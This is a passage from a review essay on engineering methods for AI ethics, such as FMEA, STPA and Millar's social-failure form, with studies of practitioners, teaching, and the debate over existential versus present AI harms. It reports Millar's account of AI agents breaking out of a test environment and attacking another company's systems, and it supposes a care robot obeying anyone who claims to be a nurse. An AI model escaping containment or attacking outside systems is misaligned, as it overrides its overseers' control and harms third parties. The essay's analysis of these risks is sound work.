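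STPA suits this problem because no part of C-bot has broken. A team using FMEA to ask how a reminder could fail might think only of late or missing reminders.

The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method and ten discussing it. Participants strongly agreed that both would bring useful structure to their work, which they said lacked common definitions and standard procedures. Many liked FMEA's ordered steps, which some said resembled exercises they already did. Participants liked that STPA begins with people and values, but expected it to need more training and more coordination between teams. Many wanted to use the methods earlier in development than their existing assessments.

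Participants were less confident when they imagined applying FMEA to systems they knew. They could easily name failure modes, such as a chatbot that responds worse to people from poorer areas, but doubted they could find them all. One research scientist said that the functions of a large model have no clear boundaries, which makes them hard to list. Another said that nobody can tell whether some future harms are "10% likely, 90% likely", which makes an occurrence score little more than a guess. Several asked whether to record effects on the company, its users or society.

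Other obstacles would have affected any method. Product teams wanted to launch, reviewers could not always act on what they found, and the people assessing the products often had the same blind spots. One product manager said the two methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at".

Participants had no expertise in safety engineering, so their enthusiasm after a five-minute introduction is weak evidence that the methods work. Their doubts deserve more weight because they came from experience of assessing real systems. Participants were especially unsure how to analyse a model with no defined use, or with many, which is a bigger problem now that companies build many products on general-purpose models. An earlier study by Martelaro and colleagues, which interviewed eight people, also concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

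### Later studies

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Delos Santos and Moon (2023) carried out FMEA and STPA themselves on text-to-image systems. They looked at data processing, the combination of the image model with other models, and the systems' use. The methods uncovered failures and hazards that pose social and ethical risks, although neither was built for that purpose. This is encouraging, but researchers who specialise in the methods may well find more than a busy product team would.

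Combining components can itself create risks. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) criticises analyses that examine an AI system piece by piece because they overlook these risks, such as when a team combines a classifier that meets a fairness condition with a harmful training dataset. A team that used FMEA on each component separately could miss them too.

More recent work has concentrated on failures that have already happened. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) identifies failure modes from public incident reports. Its researchers distinguish their method from FMEA because they work after the event and can't inspect the systems' components. Their results could still help a design team, which might otherwise list what could go wrong from imagination alone.

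The same incident can have several explanations. The expert questionnaire in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) lists 14 failure modes and lets respondents choose more than one before picking the best match. The failure modes include a system presenting false claims as facts and a professional failing to check its output. Both apply if a lawyer files a document full of cases that the system invented. A team that records only the lawyer's failure will probably write a warning for lawyers and leave the system unchanged.

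*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) gives the robot part of the work of finding social failures. Its framework for detecting failures early includes a category for instructions that conflict with social or ethical norms. To recognise such a conflict, the robot needs evidence such as people's roles, their permissions and the privacy policy. This might catch failures involving visitors, whom C-bot's designers forgot, but only if somebody has already decided what a visitor may hear.

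None of these studies compares product teams that use FMEA with teams that don't, which would be the most useful test of Millar's proposal. Even so, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, guidance from Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, lists the method as a way for project managers to identify AI risks from the requirements stage onwards.

### When people already know the risk

A better list of failures helps most when a company would otherwise release a harmful product because nobody foresaw the harm. But in *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that the hazards behind many famous disasters were well known beforehand, and that social, political and economic factors kept organisations from acting. (AUC is a common measure of how well a classifier tells two groups apart.) They discuss Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima, Bhopal and the loss of the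 space shuttle Challenger.

The Challenger accident shows that listing a possible failure doesn't ensure that it will be prevented. NASA used FMEA on the shuttle, and by 1982, more than three years before the accident, its list of critical items included the booster joint that later failed and gave the loss of the vehicle and crew as the consequence. NASA waived its requirement for a reliable backup seal and kept flying the shuttle.

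Kroll and Smart also worked on the 2022 interviews, so they see value in safety engineering despite their criticism. They want organisations to perceive and communicate risk better, trace requirements and responsibilities, and treat social and organisational dynamics as primary engineering concerns.

A list of social failures can help trace a decision to ignore a problem back to the person who made it. If an entry names the person who must fix the problem and the person who may accept the risk, an outside reviewer knows whom to ask why it was ignored.

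The same record gives people a reason to keep entries off the list. One programme manager in the 2022 interviews described teams deciding for themselves what counted as fair enough and worrying, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?" Scores are also easy to adjust. A manager who wants to release C-bot on time could lower the nurse's three scores to 4, 4 and 5 without any single change looking outrageous. The total would then be 80, which moves the reminder below the soup.

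A pass-or-fail requirement is harder to change without anyone noticing. The team could specify that C-bot must never say the name of a medicine while a second person is in the room, and test this before release. A director could still waive the requirement, as NASA did, and Mia's boss might still hear about her tablets, but the company could not claim that nobody had foreseen the problem.

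## Teaching, work with companies and the response from practice

Graduate students at the University of Ottawa can take a course called Ethics for Design, AI, and Robotics (DTI 5310). According to the university's 2026–27 course list, *Digital Transformation and Innovation (DTI)*, they read philosophy and applied ethics alongside articles from the popular media. In group workshops and projects, they also learn frameworks and tools for anticipating ethical problems. The topics include self-driving cars, smart speakers, weapons targeting and software that predicts reoffending.

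In May 2026, the university advertised for a part-time instructor to teach the course the following winter. It expected 75 students and 39 hours of teaching, according to the copy of the posting on Jobs.ca (2026). Applicants had to have taken DTI 5310 or an equivalent themselves, and to have proposed or applied practical ethics frameworks in their own research. (The posting gives one equivalent as IAI 5310, apparently a slip for IAI 5130, the code in the course list.)

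Neither the course description nor the posting mentions Millar or his lab, but he is a professor in the school that runs the course, so his methods probably feature in it. The description doesn't cover assignments or marking, so it is unclear whether students ever have to write a testable requirement. Close supervision would be difficult in any case. If the 75 students worked in groups of five, one instructor would have 15 projects to follow.

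The university reserves DTI 5310 for computer science students who concentrate on applied AI, although it treats five other course codes as equivalent. Ethics is less visible elsewhere on the list. The description of Affective and Persuasive Computing, for example, does not mention ethics, although students develop algorithms that estimate people's emotions and learn strategies for persuading them.

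### What short ethics modules changed at Northeastern

Northeastern University in Boston has tried teaching ethics within technical courses. In the autumn of 2021, two philosophers taught modules in seven sections of five computing courses. Each module took one or two 100-minute classes. Kopec and colleagues designed the modules around the conceptual part of value-sensitive design.

In the introductory AI course, students began with the Moral Machine, a website that collects people's opinions on whom a self-driving car should spare. They discussed whether public intuition is a good guide to designing such a car, a concern Millar also has about opinion polls. They then learned to list stakeholders, identify conflicts among their interests, and propose technical or policy changes. A second class covered bias in automated decisions. For homework, each student spent about an hour analysing an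 application, such as a domestic robot, including the worst that could happen if it came into wide use.

The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and surveyed students before and after the modules. Of 431 students, 189 completed both surveys properly. These students rated their agreement with four statements about ethics from 1 to 5. A fifth statement, about how sure they had been of their choice of subject before enrolling, served as a check because the modules shouldn't change their answers to it.

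| Statement, shortened | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 | +0.34 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | +0.08 |
| Any design choice the law permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 | −0.19 |
| Designers need to engage with experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 | +0.07 |
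| Check: I was sure I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 | +0.08 |

Students' answers to all four ethics statements shifted in the intended direction, but so did their answers to the check. After Kopec and colleagues adjusted for that shift, only the first and third results remained statistically significant. Agreement with the second statement, which is the closest to Millar's case for design requirements, rose no more than agreement with the check. It had little room to rise, since 64% of students had already chosen the strongest possible answer before the first class.

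Students were more enthusiastic when asked about the modules directly. Their average ratings were 4.13 for the statement that the module had made them better at noticing ethical implications and 4.03 for the statement that it had motivated them to address ethical concerns in their careers. To check whether students were just being agreeable, the researchers also asked whether the module had improved their programming. The average was only 2.58, and the researchers concluded that flattery wasn't a serious concern. That conclusion may be premature, because students who wanted to please an ethics teacher would know to give high ratings to the statements about ethics, not the one about programming.

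The study had no comparison group and measured attitudes, so it can't show whether students became better at design. Changing two attitudes in under four hours is still a respectable result, but the study is weaker evidence for a full course like Ottawa's. Kopec and colleagues suspect that one-off ethics courses have little lasting effect when they are disconnected from the rest of a degree, but they accept that a separate course might work better than their modules.

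### Companies, scholars and engineers

The University of Ottawa's profile of the lab lists no workshops, toolkits or company partners. The lab's clearest work with outside organisations is the peer-review project for Canadian federal departments. The university runs an industry project course in which teams of graduate students work for a client with help from a technical adviser. One of these teams could try out Millar's form on a real product, although the course description doesn't mention ethics.

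Scholars have taken up Millar's ideas. Rismani and Moon, for instance, based their social version of FMEA on his definition of a social failure, and Rismani's later studies grew out of that work.

There is much less evidence that engineers use Millar's methods. The Canadian government's guide, which draws on the lab's 2020 report, is for reviewers. The practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed in 2022 had only a short introduction to FMEA, and few were engineers. Millar's form was an untested sketch when he published it.

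There is even less evidence of better products. The closest is a crosswalk controller that Thornton and colleagues designed, without using Millar's form, for an experimental car that was not for sale.

### Engineers who know but cannot act

Kopec and colleagues could not tell whether their students' attitudes would survive the pressures of a job. *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* (Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins, 2026) suggests that the attitudes may survive and still make little difference. It is based on interviews with AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and university research teams. All the participants were aware of ethical problems but had little power to do anything about them. One thought that all the concerns were valid but that "none of them get raised".

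The engineers could easily name problems such as inaccurate outputs, unfair decisions and systems that are hard to explain, according to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026). Many also described safeguards they would have liked to add. The university's announcement doesn't include the number of interviewees. The researchers plan to test the findings in a larger survey.

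Vlasceanu and colleagues identify five structural barriers. C-bot, the care robot from Millar's form, can illustrate them, though the examples are invented:

- **Responsibility fragmentation.** Engineers work at a distance from the people who use the product. The person who trains C-bot's speech software never meets a patient and assumes that somebody else is thinking about visitors.
- **Compliance displacement.** Tools and checklists take the place of ethical judgement. The team ticks a box marked "privacy" because C-bot encrypts its data, although it still reads out the names of medicines.
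- **Incentive misalignment.** Leaders reward speed over rigour. The engineer who asks for another month of home trials misses a bonus.
- **Financial displacement.** Commercial pressure wears down people's ethical motivation over time. After three such requests, she stops asking.
- **Institutional skill mismatch.** Companies ask engineers to make ethical judgements for which they have no training. Nobody on the team knows how to weigh Mia's wish for a drink against her risk of falling.

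Vlasceanu and colleagues conclude that more ethics training will not fix the problem. They recommend changing incentives, holding the whole supply chain accountable and building teams from several disciplines. They also criticise what they call compliance theatre, in which a company produces documents about responsible AI without practising it. According to the University of Manchester, they want regulators to check whether companies follow their safeguards, not only whether the paperwork exists.

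The conclusion about training is a little too strong for the findings, since the fifth barrier is a lack of training. A mixed team could fill that gap without training every engineer, but someone on it would still need to know some ethics. People who agree to a long interview about ethics may also care about it more than their colleagues do. However, most of the Northeastern students already believed that designers should consider the moral implications of their choices. People in both groups cared about ethics but were less able to act on it.

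The second barrier could undermine Millar's methods. A busy team could fill in all twelve fields of his form in an afternoon without changing anything about the robot. A testable requirement, such as the one about naming medicines, is harder to fake, but engineers without the power to delay a launch can't insist on the test.

### Millar's argument in 2026

In 2016, Millar thought manufacturers had a commercial reason to evaluate the ethics of their products. He now trusts companies' self-interest much less. In PolCommTech's *Season 8 Episode 3* (2026), an October podcast from a University of Ottawa research group, he discusses why incentives, regulation and engineering culture matter. According to the show's summary, he also discusses how engineers and ethicists mean different things by "safety", which leaves harms such as misinformation and emotional dependence on chatbots unaddressed. For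 example, a team might call a chatbot safe because it never explains how to make a bomb, even if a lonely user stops seeing friends to talk to it.

Three weeks earlier, Millar (2026) had made a more combative case in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*. He argues that concern about existential risk, the risk that AI could kill everyone, has distracted people from harms that are already happening. Because existential risk always lies in the future, focusing on it diverts money, regulation and engineering effort from present harms, which look trivial by comparison and which nobody forces companies to fix. Researchers had predicted many of these harms and proposed new laws, design methods and ways of teaching engineers. In his view, the focus on existential risk, which he calls "a fervent call to inaction", helped to block those reforms.

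Millar's essay recounts that in July, OpenAI admitted its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress because AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Millar finds this absurd because the companies had, by their own accounts, already lost control of some of their systems.

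His engineering argument is that catastrophes tend to be system failures, in which small faults combine or trigger one another. Suppose C-bot accepts instructions from anyone who claims to be a nurse, it keeps no log of changes to its settings, and Mia's real nurse has stopped checking on it because it is usually right. A review might rate each fault as minor, but together they would let a stranger change the dose of a dangerous medicine unnoticed. Fixing any one of them could prevent the accident, and all three fixes are ordinary engineering work.

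This is a good reason to fix small faults, but it doesn't cover every kind of catastrophe. Somebody who uses a model to develop a bioweapon needs the model to work well, and might succeed with one that has no privacy or fairness faults. Millar is also less sure that the argument extends to existential failures, writing that "one can only guess" that they are bigger versions of catastrophic ones.

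The claim that worry about existential risk held back design reform is weaker. The Manchester researchers' five barriers include commercial pressure and rewards for speed, but not a preoccupation with extinction. When carmakers resisted the US regulator's ethics requirement in 2016, some complained that they had no method for meeting it. Millar himself gives a simpler explanation in the same essay, which is that AI companies are racing for a lucrative market under permissive laws, and a company that spends extra time and money on safety falls behind competitors that don't. If he is right, companies would have had little reason to fix small harms even if nobody had worried about large ones.

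He mentions a US Senate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would change this. It would require developers to build AI that can be slowed, paused or turned off when something goes wrong. In Millar's terms, that is a design requirement. Engineers could test the switch before release, and since every company covered by the law would need one, none would be at a competitive disadvantage for building it. The bill would still have to specify who may use the switch, and Jane and her physician disagree about the same question with her heart implant.

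### The case for putting catastrophic risk first

People who put catastrophic risk first think its size justifies the attention. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (making an AI system's goals match what people want), puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), a blog post about engineers' responsibility, quotes this estimate and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. About two weeks before Millar's essay came out, Hubinger made these comments in agreement with a colleague who had just resigned.

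Still, Hubinger's estimate makes the disagreement clear. A 10% chance of killing about eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Even a large reduction in today's harms would look small in comparison, and after an extinction nobody would be left to correct the design. The same reasoning justifies reviewing the most severe failures in an FMEA whatever their rank. But the 10% is a personal judgement, much like the occurrence scores that practitioners distrusted in 2022.

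The most important question for engineers is whether work on present harms also reduces the larger risk, and sometimes it should. Deception and people's overtrust in automation are both on Millar's list of existing problems, and either could help a dangerous system escape notice. But better privacy settings would do little to align a superintelligence. A company therefore needs both kinds of work, and Millar's essay makes a more persuasive case for funding the neglected kind than against the other.

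The two sides agree more about incentives. The colleague who resigned, Jacob Coxon, considered Anthropic's safety work sincere but said that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. Antonin notes that Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, so speaking up cost him a good deal of money. His announcement drew more than 115 million views, and lawmakers called for regulation. An engineer who resigned over the wording of a medication reminder could not expect that much attention or a similar political response.
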